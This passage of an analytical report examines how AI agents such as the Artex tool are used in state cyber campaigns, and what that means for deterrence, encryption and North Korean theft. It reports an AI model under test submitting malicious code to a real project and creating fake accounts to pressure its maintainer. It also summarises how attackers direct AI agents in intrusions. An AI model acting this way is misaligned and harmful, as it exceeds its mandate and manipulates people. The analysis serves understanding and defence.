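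By then other people had copied it. ThreatRoundup's *FBI: AI Attack Kits Are Hitting Governments* (2026) cites a count of 8,427 Artex control consoles exposed on the internet between June and late November. Researchers first saw 7,596 of them after Li withdrew the software. Some belonged to researchers and professional testers, so the total is not a count of attackers.

Vapor Panda started using Artex on 17 October. Over the next 11 days it targeted more than 200 organisations in at least 14 countries. Bot Mutiny's *CrowdStrike Says China-Linked Group Used ARTEX AI Agents and DeepSeek* (2026) summarises CrowdStrike's findings, which include extensive intrusions at two Latin American foreign ministries and a break-in at a Middle Eastern interior ministry. The hackers also targeted 19 American organisations in industries such as defence, semiconductors and nuclear power.

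The success rate of these attacks is very uncertain, because CrowdStrike has given two very different figures. *AI agents scale and speed up Chinese-linked attacks* (Zorz, 2026) reports that CrowdStrike confirmed the hackers had been active inside nine organisations. That would be less than 5% of the targets. *China-backed threat group used agentic AI pentesting tool* (Kapko, 2026) gives a figure of about 140, or about 70% of the targets, which includes both confirmed victims and organisations where CrowdStrike had moderate confidence of a break-in.

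| | GTG-1002 | Vapor Panda |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Anthropic, November 2025 | CrowdStrike, October 2026 |
| Attribution | A Chinese state-sponsored group | A Chinese state-backed group |
| AI used | Claude | Artex, mostly with the Chinese model DeepSeek |
| Targets | About 30 | More than 200 in 11 days |
| Successful intrusions | A handful | Nine confirmed; about 140 including less certain cases |
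| What people did | Chose targets and approved important steps | Chose targets, supplied stolen material and gave instructions at decision points |

CrowdStrike also had something to gain, since it sells software for detecting intrusions and advised potential victims to monitor their devices and accounts more closely. Bot Mutiny points out that neither CrowdStrike's report nor the news story it summarises cites confirmation from a government or a victim. But the evidence about the AI is fairly direct, because the hackers intermittently left their controller exposed online and CrowdStrike recovered transcripts of the agents at work.

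Those transcripts are less helpful for identifying the hackers' employer. The operator wrote instructions in Chinese, but many people who write Chinese don't work for Chinese intelligence. *Chinese-Speaking Operator Uses AI Agents to Target Government and Education Systems*, from the security company Hunt.io, describes a separate campaign that used Claude and two Chinese models. That campaign's most extensive break-in was at the government of Beijing's Fengtai district, which would be an odd target for a Chinese intelligence service.

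The use of Artex is also weak evidence of who is behind an intrusion, because anyone can get the software. In November, the CIA and at least two other American intelligence agencies found a breach in a system for analysing public information. The Straits Times' *US spy agencies suffer breach of some unclassified information* (2026) reports that investigators did not know who was responsible, but that early signs, including the use of Artex, suggested China. Microsoft's *What defenders need to know about ARTEX* (2026) lists Salt Typhoon among the groups abusing Artex, alongside North Korean groups such as Onyx Sleet.

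Chinese state hackers have also used Artex to reach many victims through one supplier. *China APT Uses AI Pentest Tool Artex in ConnectWise Attacks* (Arghire, 2026) reports that Storm-0940, a different Chinese group, targeted hundreds of organisations in a campaign involving the software company ConnectWise and gained privileged access to some of them. Criminals have used Artex for money. *FBI warning* (JC Post, 2026) describes attacks on South Korean financial institutions in which hackers stole the personal information of about 67,000 people.

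### Speed, cost and human labour

CrowdStrike's Adam Meyers told Kapko that human hackers typically send up to 40 commands an hour, while Vapor Panda's agents sometimes sent more than 1,500. *Microsoft: China's Salt Typhoon hackers are using Artex* (Greig, 2026) reports Microsoft's finding that Artex rapidly retries variations of the same technique. Many of the extra commands are therefore likely to be failed attempts that a skilled person would have skipped, so the difference in command rates probably overstates the difference in productivity.

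A smaller campaign shows more clearly how people and AI divide the work. Zorz describes a report by the security company Kaspersky on intrusions at schools and universities in Africa and Latin America. The attackers broke in by hand, explored for about a day and then did nothing for two weeks. They then brought in an AI agent, which mapped the network in about five hours. A few days later, the agent spread to more machines and copied a database in less than an hour. Going from installing the agent to controlling the main administrator accounts took three to four days. Much of that time was spent waiting, so the agent's speed no longer limited the operation.

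The AI also seems to have been cheap. In one Vapor Panda intrusion, the planning agents read roughly 1.4 billion tokens, the fragments of text that language models process. At an assumed price of 30 cents per million tokens, this would have cost the hackers about $420. The estimate excludes the text the models produced, the servers and the people, but $420 is still very little for a government to spend on breaking into an important organisation.

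Vapor Panda's agents also relied on data the group already had. To get into a Greek government network, the operator gave the agent material from a 2022 mail-server export and an access key that the operator said came from a 2024 leak. Hackers with a large store of stolen data can therefore get more out of the same software than beginners can.

Still, beginners can now do more. The FBI warned in November that Artex lets people with little technical expertise attack many targets at once, and that some intrusions had gone from choosing a target to privileged access in under three hours. In December, the FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks* (2026) called Artex one example of a broader shift towards largely automated attacks. ThreatRoundup notes that people still choose the targets and supervise the work, and that the FBI did not say how many incidents there had been.

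CrowdStrike reported about 45 attacks by AI agents in September 2026 and 126 in the first 30 days of October. Part of the increase may come from defenders learning what to look for. Artex makes this easier because, by default, it does nothing to hide its activity.

The known campaigns are probably not typical. Anthropic could see GTG-1002 because the hackers used its model, and CrowdStrike could read Vapor Panda's transcripts because the group was careless with its controller. A state that ran a downloadable model on its own well-protected servers would avoid both mistakes. Public reports may therefore understate both how much states use AI for hacking and how skilled they are at it.

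Both Microsoft and CrowdStrike found that hackers were using Artex to do familiar things faster. Cornelißen (2026), in *ARTEX*, reports that Vapor Panda probably adopted it to gain more access in less time, not because it had a new mission. But being able to attack more targets may change which ones are worth attacking. A government with few skilled hackers has to choose between a large foreign ministry and a small think tank, but it can try both if agents do most of the work.

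### Spying is not sabotage

The GTG-1002 and Vapor Panda campaigns sought information or lasting access, so neither is evidence that AI agents can black out a city. Many organisations use the same email and account systems, so an agent can reuse much of what works against one ministry when it attacks another. But sabotaging a power station also requires understanding that station's equipment and how its staff would respond. Even Russia's experienced hackers failed to disable protective equipment near Kyiv in 2016.

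The lack of damage is not evidence of restraint either, because spies usually want to keep reading their victims' messages, and wrecking the network would stop them. Vapor Panda left hidden access at the nine organisations where CrowdStrike confirmed its presence, which could be useful for disruption later. Agents can therefore already do much of the work of pre-positioning in ordinary office networks, whatever the operator intends to do with the access.

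AI-driven operations can already carry out simpler kinds of destruction. Microsoft's *Threat intelligence* page describes one that attacked cloud accounts and deleted the victim's resources. Microsoft's summary does not blame a state. Deleting files requires much less specialist knowledge than damaging a turbine, but it can still stop a company from working, as happened when Stryker's devices were wiped.

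Stanton (2026) notes in *What is ARTEX?* that officials had not linked Artex to the American outages of November 2026, although the FBI happened to publish its warning just as the outages began.

### Measured ability

Controlled tests give a clearer idea of what the most capable models can do. In April 2026 Anthropic restricted access to a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, because it was much better at hacking than earlier models. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI, had it attack a simulated company network. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32 steps of the attack, which it did in three of ten attempts. The simulation had no active defenders, so the result is weak evidence of how the model would do against a well-guarded network.

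In June, the research organisation Epoch AI published *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?*, a review of the public evidence. Epoch found a real jump in Mythos' ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the previous trend, but could not tell whether Mythos was much better in practice at finding them. Exploiting flaws is the more useful skill for many attackers, because a software company that publishes a fix also reveals a weakness in older versions. An attacker who can quickly turn that information into a working attack can target everyone who has not yet installed the fix.

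More capable agents may not be easier to control. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute tested a later model, Claude Mythos 5, with internet access and without its cyber safeguards. The model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. The institute reported that no harm resulted. A government using such an agent could not safely assume that it would attack only the intended target.

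Restricting access to the best American models helps only against hackers who need them. Vapor Panda worked mostly with DeepSeek, whose Chinese developer lets anyone download its models. The group also used a second model, which CrowdStrike could not identify and which may have been more capable. But the campaign used familiar techniques, and many of its targets had ordinary weaknesses, such as keys that nobody had changed in years.

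### What defenders gained

Through a programme called Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to selected organisations so that they could find and fix flaws in their own software before attackers did. Mozilla said that one new version of its Firefox browser fixed 271 flaws that the model had found. That is a large gain for defenders, because everyone who updates Firefox benefits.

AI can also write patches for software flaws. In 2025 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, held the final of a contest for fully automated systems. The systems found 54 flaws that the organisers had planted in widely used software and patched 43 of them, at an average cost of about $152 per task. The contest did not test whether anyone would install the patches, and defenders often fail to do so. American water utilities, for example, were slow to disconnect exposed controllers that they did not need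 AI to find.

Defenders also need to react faster once an intruder is inside. Constantin (2026), in *FBI says ARTEX shows a shift to 'largely automated cyberattacks'*, reports that the FBI wants organisations to contain these attacks automatically, while still requiring a person to approve payments. If an agent can gain privileged access in a few hours, a security team that only works office hours may respond too late. However, automatic containment could cut off a system that people need if there is a false alarm.

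Exposing attackers may also set them back less than it used to. When a security company publishes details of a group's tools, the group usually has to replace them. A Lawfare commentary predicts that hackers who have learned to speed up development with AI will return relatively quickly. Microsoft warns that Artex users already change the technical details that simple filters detect, so it recommends watching for the software's unusually rapid behaviour instead.

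AI will probably help some organizations more than others. In 2025 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre predicted a growing divide by 2027 between systems that keep up with AI-enabled threats and a large number that become more vulnerable. Browser makers and big banks can afford security teams that test AI's findings and install fixes quickly. A small water company may have one technician and equipment it cannot update without shutting down a pump.

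## How AI changes the reasons for holding back

AI affects every premise of the argument for restraint: how much harm each side can do, what each knows about the other, and whether the victim can identify the attacker and will respond. It also affects how much time leaders have to decide and how well they can control an attack once it starts. So far, AI has done more to increase the possible harm than to make retaliation more certain.

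### How much harm each side can do

Bahrami, Chang and colleagues (2026) argue in *The End of the Gray Zone?* that AI is bringing cyberattacks close to the effect of physical ones. They say cyber weapons have so far been limited by what the scholar Lennart Maschmeyer calls the subversive trilemma, in which an operation that gains speed, intensity or control tends to lose some of the other two. Hackers who work quickly, for instance, have less time to study a target, so they may do little damage or break the wrong thing. Bahrami and colleagues attribute the trilemma to the limits of human labour, since a team can study only so many networks and write only so many attack tools. AI agents could do far more of this work at once, though the paper leaves open whether they would remove the trilemma or only ease it.

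Bahrami and colleagues compare the speed of attack with the speed of recovery. Suppose hackers disable ten substations a day and engineers restore eight. The backlog grows by two a day, reaching 60 after a month. If the engineers could restore 12 a day, no backlog would build up. AI speeds up the attack, but repairs still depend on people inspecting equipment, and replacing a very large transformer can take 18 months to three years. To people living through such an attack, the effects might seem no different from those of bombing the grid.

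The argument is weak in assuming that the attack could continue at full speed. Engineers can restore power by hand, as Ukraine's did in 2015, and an AI agent cannot reach controls that they have taken off the network. Lasting damage would therefore usually require wrecking equipment, which is possible. In the Aurora test of 2007, researchers at Idaho National Laboratory destroyed a 27-ton diesel generator by repeatedly connecting it to the grid out of step, though they had only one machine to attack and a setup built for the purpose.

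Bahrami and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has tested their scenario for a whole regional grid and that no complete public example exists of a strategic campaign run with AI. Their strongest example is Israel's suspected operations against Iran, including the 2025 attack on Bank Sepah, but they find no confirmed change in Iran's behaviour, and their evidence about AI mostly concerns intelligence analysis and the selection of targets for airstrikes. The two lead authors also work for AI security companies. The paper makes a good case that AI raises the possible harm, but a much weaker one that cyberattacks already rival bombs.

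AI helps defenders too, but a common view is that attackers will gain first. Bahrami and colleagues give three reasons to expect attackers to lead for now. An attacker needs only one way in, it can use AI without the procurement and compliance rules that slow defenders down, and institutions have not yet worked out how to organise AI-based defence. Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) describes an August letter in which more than 100 companies warned that organisations had only months to prepare. In the same letter, quoted in Insurance Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Urge Cyber Defense Action as AI Models Improve* (2026), the companies urged organisations to use this "defenders' window" to fix weaknesses built up over years.

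Many of the signatories sell AI or security services, so they stand to gain from the urgency. Still, the first half of the view fits the spread of AI-run intrusions in the autumn of 2026, while the second half is a forecast. Utilities update their equipment slowly, so defence could catch up in browsers long before it does in the power and water systems that states would threaten in order to deter each other.

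### What each side knows about the other

Bahrami and colleagues think that, with AI, a state could lose less by revealing what it can do. If its agents keep finding new ways into a rival's systems, it can reveal one without losing much, and the rival will know that it can probably find another. This requires a continuous supply, and a state with only one route into a grid's control system would lose as much by revealing it as before.

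Rivals can also learn something from public tests of AI models, and they can try many of the same models themselves. But a government that relies on test scores can underestimate the threat. In their March 2026 paper, Bahrami and colleagues cite research in which leading models scored about 50% or less on several hacking tests. When the researchers combined models into ARTEMIS, a system of cooperating agents, it came second overall against ten professionals on a university network of 8,000 machines.

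Some of the most capable models are not public. VandeHei (2026) reports in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that the NSA examines unreleased American models more thoroughly than the public knows. Washington may therefore have a good idea of what these models can do while Beijing has to guess.

Lonergan (2025), in *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, argues that AI could help a government interpret intelligence and judge a rival's abilities and intentions more accurately, if the data are sound. But Lonergan also points out that AI systems are opaque even to the engineers who build them, and that companies and armed forces have reasons to keep them secret, so it is hard to show a rival what they can do. Better information may also fail to change minds, as Schneider and colleagues' wargame suggested.

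### Identifying the attacker and answering

AI probably makes attackers harder to identify. Shared tools such as Artex reveal little about who is using them, and as the number of capable attackers grows, each attack has more possible suspects. In Baliga and colleagues' model, this kind of doubt about who attacked can make all attackers more aggressive.

AI companies' records of customer requests, which exposed GTG-1002, are a new source of evidence. But they will mostly expose attackers who are careless or need the best commercial models.

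AI's effect on retaliation is less clear. Lonergan argues that autonomous systems can make a threat more credible because they could respond quickly and would be hard to stop. But they can also weaken reassurance. If a government lets an AI agent decide whether to retaliate and cannot easily recall the agent, or if a rival suspects this, the rival has less reason to think that holding back will keep it safe.

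The simple model can show how these effects oppose each other. In the original example of a severe attack, the chance of a response was 0.5 and the attacker's expected cost was 16. If automation raises that chance to 0.9, the expected cost rises to 0.8 × 0.9 × 40 = 28.8, which strengthens deterrence. But suppose that, in a tense crisis, the same system also has a 0.5 chance of striking a state that has done nothing. Holding back would then have an expected cost of 0.5 × 40 = 20. Attacking would add only 8.8, which is less than the gain of 10, so the state would attack. If the chance of a mistaken strike were only 0.1, attacking would add 24.8, and the state would still hold back.

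### Time to decide and control over spread

AI shortens the time available for defence much more than the time available for retaliation. Defenders may have only hours to stop an AI agent, but a government can spend weeks identifying who blacked out a city and still retaliate, as long as its armed forces can still operate. It therefore has little need to automate the decision to retaliate.

The exception is an attack that might disable the means of retaliation. Some vulnerable teams in Schneider and colleagues' game planned to automate nuclear launch because of this risk. Trump and Xi's reported understanding that AI should not act autonomously in major military actions would help if both governments kept to it.

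AI could make cyberattacks more tempting by giving states better control over how far the damage spreads. Fear that damage would spread was the main reason the United States did not launch a cyberattack on Iraq's banks in 2003. Unlike NotPetya, an AI agent could in principle check whose network it was in before doing damage. Bahrami and colleagues expect autonomous targeting to preserve the precision that human operators lose when rushed.

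Agents can also do things their operators did not intend, as Claude Mythos 5 did in the UK AI Security Institute's test. But leaders act on the risk they perceive. If they wrongly believe an agent will hit only its target, they will lose one of their better-documented reasons for caution, and the damage may still spread.

### When to use a hidden access

AI may also change how long a state is willing to keep secret access to a rival's system in reserve. Axelrod and Iliev (2014), in *Timing of cyber conflict*, built a simple mathematical model of this choice. In the model, the state knows how much is at stake now but not how much will be at stake later. Using the access may expose it, while waiting gives the rival time to find and fix the flaw that allows it.

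The model depends on two probabilities. Persistence, P, is the chance that the access will still work next turn if the state does not use it. Stealth, S, is the chance that it will still work if the state does. Each turn, the stakes are equally likely to be any whole number from 1 to 6, like the roll of a die. The state picks a threshold and uses the access whenever the stakes are at least that high. The value of the access is then

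V = aG / [(1 − wP) + aw(P − S)]

where a is the chance that the stakes reach the threshold, G is the average stakes when they do, and w is a discount factor, because a gain next turn is worth less than one now. With w = 0.9 and S = 0.3, the results are:

| Use the access when the stakes are | Value if P = 0.95 | Value if P = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 or more | 4.79 | 4.79 |
| 2 or more | 5.27 | **4.87** |
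| 3 or more | 5.61 | 4.69 |
| 4 or more | **5.71** | 4.20 |
| 5 or more | 5.39 | 3.33 |
| 6 | 4.12 | 1.98 |

When an unused access is very likely to survive, the best rule is to use it only when the stakes are 4 or more. That threshold falls to 2 when the chance of survival drops to 0.6.

The reason is that using the access reduces its future value to the state. At the higher persistence, using it cuts the chance of still having it next turn from 0.95 to 0.3. That loss is worth 0.9 × 0.65 × 5.71, or about 3.3, so the state should wait unless at least 4 is at stake. At the lower persistence, the state may soon lose the access anyway. Using it only cuts the chance from 0.6 to 0.3, and the loss is worth about 1.3.

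In 2014 Axelrod and Iliev had reason to think persistence was often high. They cited evidence that, over three years, people independently rediscovered only about 3 to 5% of the hundreds of flaws found in two popular browsers. AI is likely to raise that rate, and so lower persistence, if many organisations point similar models at the same software. It could also lower persistence by helping defenders notice intruders who rely on stolen passwords instead of software flaws.

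Stuxnet is an early example of the same pressure to attack soon. It depended on four previously unknown flaws, so fixing any one of them might have disabled it, but its designers had hidden it well. Axelrod and Iliev's model suggests that a state should use such a weapon early, and the attackers apparently did.

The threshold also falls when lost access is easily replaced. Suppose persistence stays at 0.95, but a state that loses its access has an even chance of finding equally good access by the next turn. The best threshold then falls from 4 to 3. Bahrami and colleagues think abundant access would make threats more credible, but by this reasoning it would also make states readier to attack.

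Axelrod and Iliev's model does not include a rival who retaliates, though they suggested a two-sided version as future work. A crude way to add the threat of retaliation is to subtract its expected loss from the stakes. At the lower persistence, an expected loss of 3 per use would again make it best to attack only when the stakes are 4 or more. Mutual vulnerability can therefore offset the pressure to attack early, but only if the threatened punishment becomes larger or more certain.

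### Fewer accesses to use

Faster discovery also leaves attackers with fewer accesses, which matters a great deal because the lower threshold barely changes how often a state uses each one. In the example, a state following the best rule would use an access 1.33 times on average at the higher persistence and 1.28 times at the lower one. At the lower persistence, it attacks sooner and over smaller matters, but not more often. If defenders also closed half of all the accesses, the total number of attacks would fall by about half.

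Axelrod and Iliev expected the supply of flaws to grow instead. When they wrote, people who discovered flaws could sell them to governments, and there seemed to be plenty left to find. Researchers had found more than 400 serious flaws in Firefox and more than 800 in Chrome over three years, and each new version could bring more. Whether the supply grows or shrinks therefore depends on who finds the flaws. Mozilla fixed some with the help of Claude Mythos Preview, and attackers can no longer use those against an up-to-date Firefox browser.

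The timing is less reassuring, because a state has a reason to use its accesses early as soon as it expects them to be found, while the supply shrinks only after defenders install the fixes. During that interval, governments still hold accesses they collected when unused access was likely to last. If attackers gain from AI before defenders, the temptation to use those old accesses will be greatest then.

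The victim would get some benefit in return, because a way into its systems that a rival uses in a trade dispute may no longer work in a war. For a country worried about Chinese pre-positioning, a larger number of minor attacks in peacetime could mean fewer serious ones during a fight over Taiwan.

### A cyber form of mutual assured destruction

During the Cold War, mutual assured destruction meant that each superpower could devastate the other even after suffering a nuclear attack. Healey and Snyder think this has been an unlikely route to stability in cyberspace because cyber capabilities have never been destructive enough. Because AI is increasing both vulnerability and offensive capability, they now call it "slightly more plausible".

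That claim is rightly cautious, because greater destructive power is not enough for mutual restraint if the ability to retaliate doesn't last. Hidden access to a target's systems can stop working when the target updates its software, unlike a missile on a submarine. If each hidden access has a 95% chance of surviving a turn, about 86% will still work after three turns. If the chance is 60%, only about 22% will.

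A state could keep replacing lost accesses, as Bahrami and colleagues propose, but it would have to break into its rival's infrastructure continually, and the rival might reasonably interpret these intrusions as preparations for an attack. A nuclear submarine can hide in the ocean without entering anyone's territory, whereas a hidden access for cyber retaliation has to be inside the systems the rival is trying to protect.

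Healey and Snyder also describe a different route to stability, in which a dollar spent on defence offsets more than a dollar spent on attack. They do not see this in cyberspace now or expect it soon. AI might eventually help bring it about by making flaws cheap to find and fix. But states would then be safer because attacks failed, which is deterrence by denial. Each improvement in defence would make the two sides less vulnerable to each other, so governments cannot fully pursue both kinds of stability for the same systems.

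### Mutual assured AI malfunction

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang have proposed using mutual vulnerability to restrain the development of AI itself. They worry that a state about to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, might soon be able to dominate its rivals, which would tempt those rivals to strike first. Under their strategy of "mutual assured AI malfunction", each great power could sabotage the other's most advanced AI projects, by cyberattack or, if necessary, by bombing data centres. Neither would then expect a race for dominance to succeed.

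Lonergan doubts that such a threat could work. A state has to tell its rival what not to do, but nobody can define the forbidden capability precisely or name a reliable sign that a rival is close to it. Development may also be gradual, with no clear threshold, and building a powerful system is not the same as putting it to military use. If governments expect superintelligence to bring an enormous advantage, they may accept almost any punishment to get it. In the simple model, B would be too large for any plausible threat to outweigh.

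She thinks states have a better chance of deterring particular uses of military AI than its development. But she allows that credible threats against the electricity, data centres and chips that AI depends on might influence a rival. She also cites Edward Geist, who argues that AI may help armed forces deceive each other more than it helps them see everything. If he is right, a disarming strike would be less likely to succeed, and the danger the proposal is meant to prevent would be smaller.

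Another difficulty is that a state that can break into a rival's AI laboratory may prefer to copy the work rather than wreck it. The laboratory might not be able to tell which the intruder intended. The strategy also depends on laboratories remaining vulnerable to sabotage, but the companies that run them are trying to keep intruders out. Even if the strategy slowed the race for superintelligence, it would give states a new reason to break into each other's networks.

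### Shared software and encryption

Rival states run much of the same software and protect their data with much of the same cryptography, so a state that finds a weakness in a rival's systems has often found one in its own. This kind of mutual vulnerability does not depend on retaliation, because anyone else who finds the same weakness can use it.

A government that finds a software flaw can exploit it secretly or have it fixed for everyone. The NSA kept EternalBlue for its own use, but the tool leaked and became part of NotPetya, whose victims included American companies. AI makes such secrets riskier to keep, because a rival is more likely to find the same flaw. A government that depends heavily on the affected software has a stronger reason to get it fixed, even though the fix destroys its own weapon. A government that depends on it less may prefer to attack while it can.

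Encryption is the most important example, because it protects bank transfers, private messages and government secrets, and lets computers check that a software update came from the software's maker. China has its own encryption standards, but SM2, one of the main ones, uses elliptic curves, as many Western systems do. Using different programs does not help if both depend on a mathematical problem that turns out to be easier than expected.

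AI models began finding weaknesses of this kind in 2026. In July, Anthropic published *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), which described an attack on HAWK, a proposed digital signature method, and another on a simplified version of AES, a widely used cipher. Neither attack affected systems in use.

The later discoveries were more serious. On 2 December the NSA and two other American agencies announced that AI companies had found weaknesses in some encryption now in use. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that the agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat". Paoletto's *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* notes that the NSA did not identify the affected systems.

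In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said their researchers had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and have always existed. They do not affect the American standards for post-quantum encryption, which uses different mathematics that should resist quantum computers. The companies restricted access to the findings and withheld their methods. They also plan to move their own systems to the new standards by the first half of 2027, several years earlier than they had intended.

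VandeHei reports that the companies have not broken the encryption but believe they plausibly could with enough computing power. The two American companies found weaknesses separately, within months of each other, so a foreign laboratory may soon do the same.

The Jerusalem Post's *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*, a Reuters report from 7 December, cites two unnamed sources who said that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had all paused AI-powered cryptography research at the NSA's request. VandeHei was unsure whether all three had paused. The joint statement does not mention a pause, and it defends testing models for code-breaking abilities on the grounds that early discovery gives defenders time to act.

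According to Reuters, the NSA is also considering security clearances for people doing sensitive work of this kind, limits on what commercial users can do, and a right to see important findings first. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the government was right to decide who sees what.

Pausing research is different from declining to attack. VandeHei reports that one fear among intelligence officials was that China could steal the work, so the pause may have been meant to keep a possible weapon from a rival. The NSA's two jobs, breaking other countries' codes and protecting American ones, also conflict here, though seeing discoveries first would help with both. However, the agency has publicly urged a faster move to post-quantum encryption, which would make the weaknesses much less useful to its own spies. This suggests that American exposure mattered more than the chance to read foreign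 messages, although the NSA's guidance was aimed mainly at the government's most sensitive networks and their contractors.

A pause in American research helps only until someone else makes the same discoveries. Anthropic and OpenAI point out that theirs are not the only laboratories, and they cite the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's argument that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries. This is a good reason to use any pause to replace the vulnerable encryption, but a weaker objection to keeping the methods secret in the meantime, because publishing them would help attackers immediately, while many organisations need years to replace their encryption.

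In July the cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted by Willison (2026), thought this was an ideal time for AI to become good at breaking codes, because the world was already replacing its old ones. His exception was the possibility that AI would undermine all the mathematical problems that encryption relies on. The weaknesses disclosed in December leave the new standards intact, so they are consistent with his more hopeful scenario.

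Shared exposure has not stopped states from preparing to exploit such weaknesses. The NSA warned that adversaries are already collecting encrypted information to decrypt later (Chan, 2026, *Tech companies back US call to upgrade encryption systems*). New encryption cannot protect messages that a spy has already copied. States will also move to the new standards at different speeds. A state that finishes first could exploit the old encryption with much less to fear from others doing the same, so for several years this vulnerability may be less mutual than it is now.

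## Small states as attackers and as targets

North Korea has much less to lose online than the great powers. Most of its people have no access to the internet, it trades little, and it is already under heavy sanctions. Yet its hackers are among the most successful in the world. If AI lets more governments with little to lose carry out harmful cyberattacks, mutual vulnerability will restrain a smaller share of the states that can do so.

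### The Binance theft

Around 29 October 2026, hackers stole about $6.3 billion in cryptocurrency from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange. The FBI and the US Secret Service blamed a North Korean group called TraderTraitor that weekend (Greig, 2026, *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft*). The theft was nearly as large as the total North Korean hackers had stolen by the end of 2025, which the analytics firm Chainalysis estimated at about $6.75 billion (The Korea Times, 2025, *N. Korea ramps up cybertheft following $2.3 bil. crypto haul*).

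The Korea Herald's *Binance says fake job interviews, AI tool used in $6 bln theft* (2026) gives the company's account. In September a fake recruiter held video interviews and sent out a test assignment containing malware that security software did not detect. On 20 October the hackers used one of Binance's internal AI tools to reach a credential for installing software on its systems, and they later used that access to commit the theft.

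The AI tool belonged to the victim, and Binance's account does not show that AI agents ran the attack. The hackers did automate the laundering, moving money to a new digital wallet about every 25 seconds. But a co-founder of Elliptic, a firm that traces cryptocurrency, told reporters this was probably ordinary automation under human supervision.

### Why sanctions and indictments have not stopped the thefts

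American officials named North Korea as the culprit within days, so the obstacle was how little they had left to threaten it with, rather than attribution. Kim Yo-jong, the sister of North Korea's leader, called the FBI's finding a "grave political provocation".

Cyber retaliation against North Korea would achieve little. In January 2022 an American hacker known as P4x, angry that North Korean spies had targeted him, said he had taken down the country's internet on his own. But North Korea has only a few dozen websites (Phaup 2022), and the outage did not affect the separate internal network that most North Koreans use (Crossing Borders, *One American Hacker Took Down North Korea’s Internet for Revenge*).

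New sanctions also add little, because the United States and the United Nations have already imposed so many over North Korea's nuclear weapons. North Korea could not expect relief from those just by giving up hacking. American prosecutors have charged several North Korean hackers since 2018, but the accused can avoid arrest by staying at home or in friendly countries. Military retaliation for a theft would be out of proportion, and North Korea has nuclear weapons and artillery within range of Seoul.

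In the simple model's first example, an attacker stood to gain 10 and had an expected cost of 16. Reducing the harm from retaliation from 40 to 5 changes the result:

| Attacker | B | p | q | C | Expected cost | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has a lot to lose | 10 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 40 | 16 | Holds back |
| Has little to lose | 10 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 5 | 2 | Attacks |
| Has little to lose and is certain to face retaliation | 10 | 1 | 1 | 5 | 5 | Attacks |

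The last row shows that the attacker would still gain more than it lost even if the victim always identified it and always responded. Better attribution and firmer resolve would therefore not be enough to deter the attack.

For North Korea, C is small only while the response stays within computer networks, courts and sanctions. If North Korean hackers killed many Americans or South Koreans, their governments might respond with force, and C would be very large. North Korea has launched destructive attacks, such as one in 2013 that disabled tens of thousands of computers at South Korean banks and broadcasters, but it is not publicly known to have blacked out a city. It may fear a military response, or it may prefer attacks that make money.

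### Taking back the money

American authorities have had more success at reducing what North Korea gains from cryptocurrency theft than at penalizing it. The US Department of Justice's *United States Files Action to Recover More Than $1 Billion in Cryptocurrency* (2026) reported on 23 November that the government had helped to freeze, seize or return more than $2.9 billion since the Binance theft. The department also went to court to take permanent ownership of $1.1 billion of it. This weakens a claim in 38 North's *From Digital Kleptocracy to Rogue Crypto-Superpower* (2026), published before the theft, that sanctions cannot reach North Korea's stolen cryptocurrency.

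Even so, about $3.4 billion was missing, far more than North Korean hackers had stolen in any earlier year. Speed seems to have mattered most. Private experts put the frozen amount at about $3 billion on 2 November, so the authorities froze little more in the next three weeks. Returning stolen money takes longer than freezing it. In early December Binance recovered $28 million, which The Korea Daily's *Binance hack recovery* (2026) called the first major recovery.

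The freezes may also have hurt Chinese money launderers rather than North Korea. Michael Barnhart, a researcher at the security company DTEX, told Greig that TraderTraitor quickly passes stolen funds to the launderers for a lump sum or a percentage, and that they then bear the risk of losing the funds. RUSI's *North Korea turns to crime networks, mules to launder stolen crypto* (2026) adds that the proceeds can move through organised crime and cash, where investigators cannot follow them on the blockchain, the public record of transactions. If Barnhart is right, freezes will reduce North Korea's income mainly by making launderers pay less for stolen funds in future.

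Theft on this scale may give North Korea something to lose online after all. A government that keeps its savings in cryptocurrency depends on exchanges, and its enemies can freeze or steal what it holds. Predatory Sparrow's theft from an Iranian exchange in 2025 showed the risk. However, North Korea can limit this exposure by cashing out quickly, and any money it lost would be money it had stolen.

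### How many states can attack regularly

North Korea spent years building its hacking units. William Akoto, a political scientist, argues that states become regular attackers only after paying high fixed costs and building considerable capability. American University's *William Akoto, Cyber Conflict as Statecraft* summarises his study of state-linked cyber incidents from 2000 to 2020. States with low or middling capabilities were unlikely to become regular attackers, but the chance rose sharply among highly capable ones. States that became regular attackers rarely stopped.

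That last finding fits North Korea and suggests why punishment often comes too late. Once a government has hacking units with staff, budgets and a record of success, it has strong internal reasons to keep using them. Akoto also found that openness to trade did not reliably predict whether a state attacked persistently. This is some evidence against entanglement as a general restraint. But his data combine many kinds of operation, so like Soesanto's examples of spying and theft, they are weak evidence about the most damaging attacks.

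Akoto can count only incidents that became public, so states that hide their operations well may look inactive. His data also end before AI could do much of an attacker's work, so they show only how high the barrier to attacking was before then.

Max Smeets (2022) writes in *Building a Cyber Force Is Even Harder Than You Thought* that more than 40 states had publicly set up some kind of military cyber command by 2022, but far fewer could use one effectively. He lists five requirements for an effective force: people, exploits, tools, infrastructure and organisation. The people include linguists, lawyers and strategists as well as hackers, and analysts have to predict how the staff of a target network will react. The infrastructure includes practice networks for training and for testing attacks.

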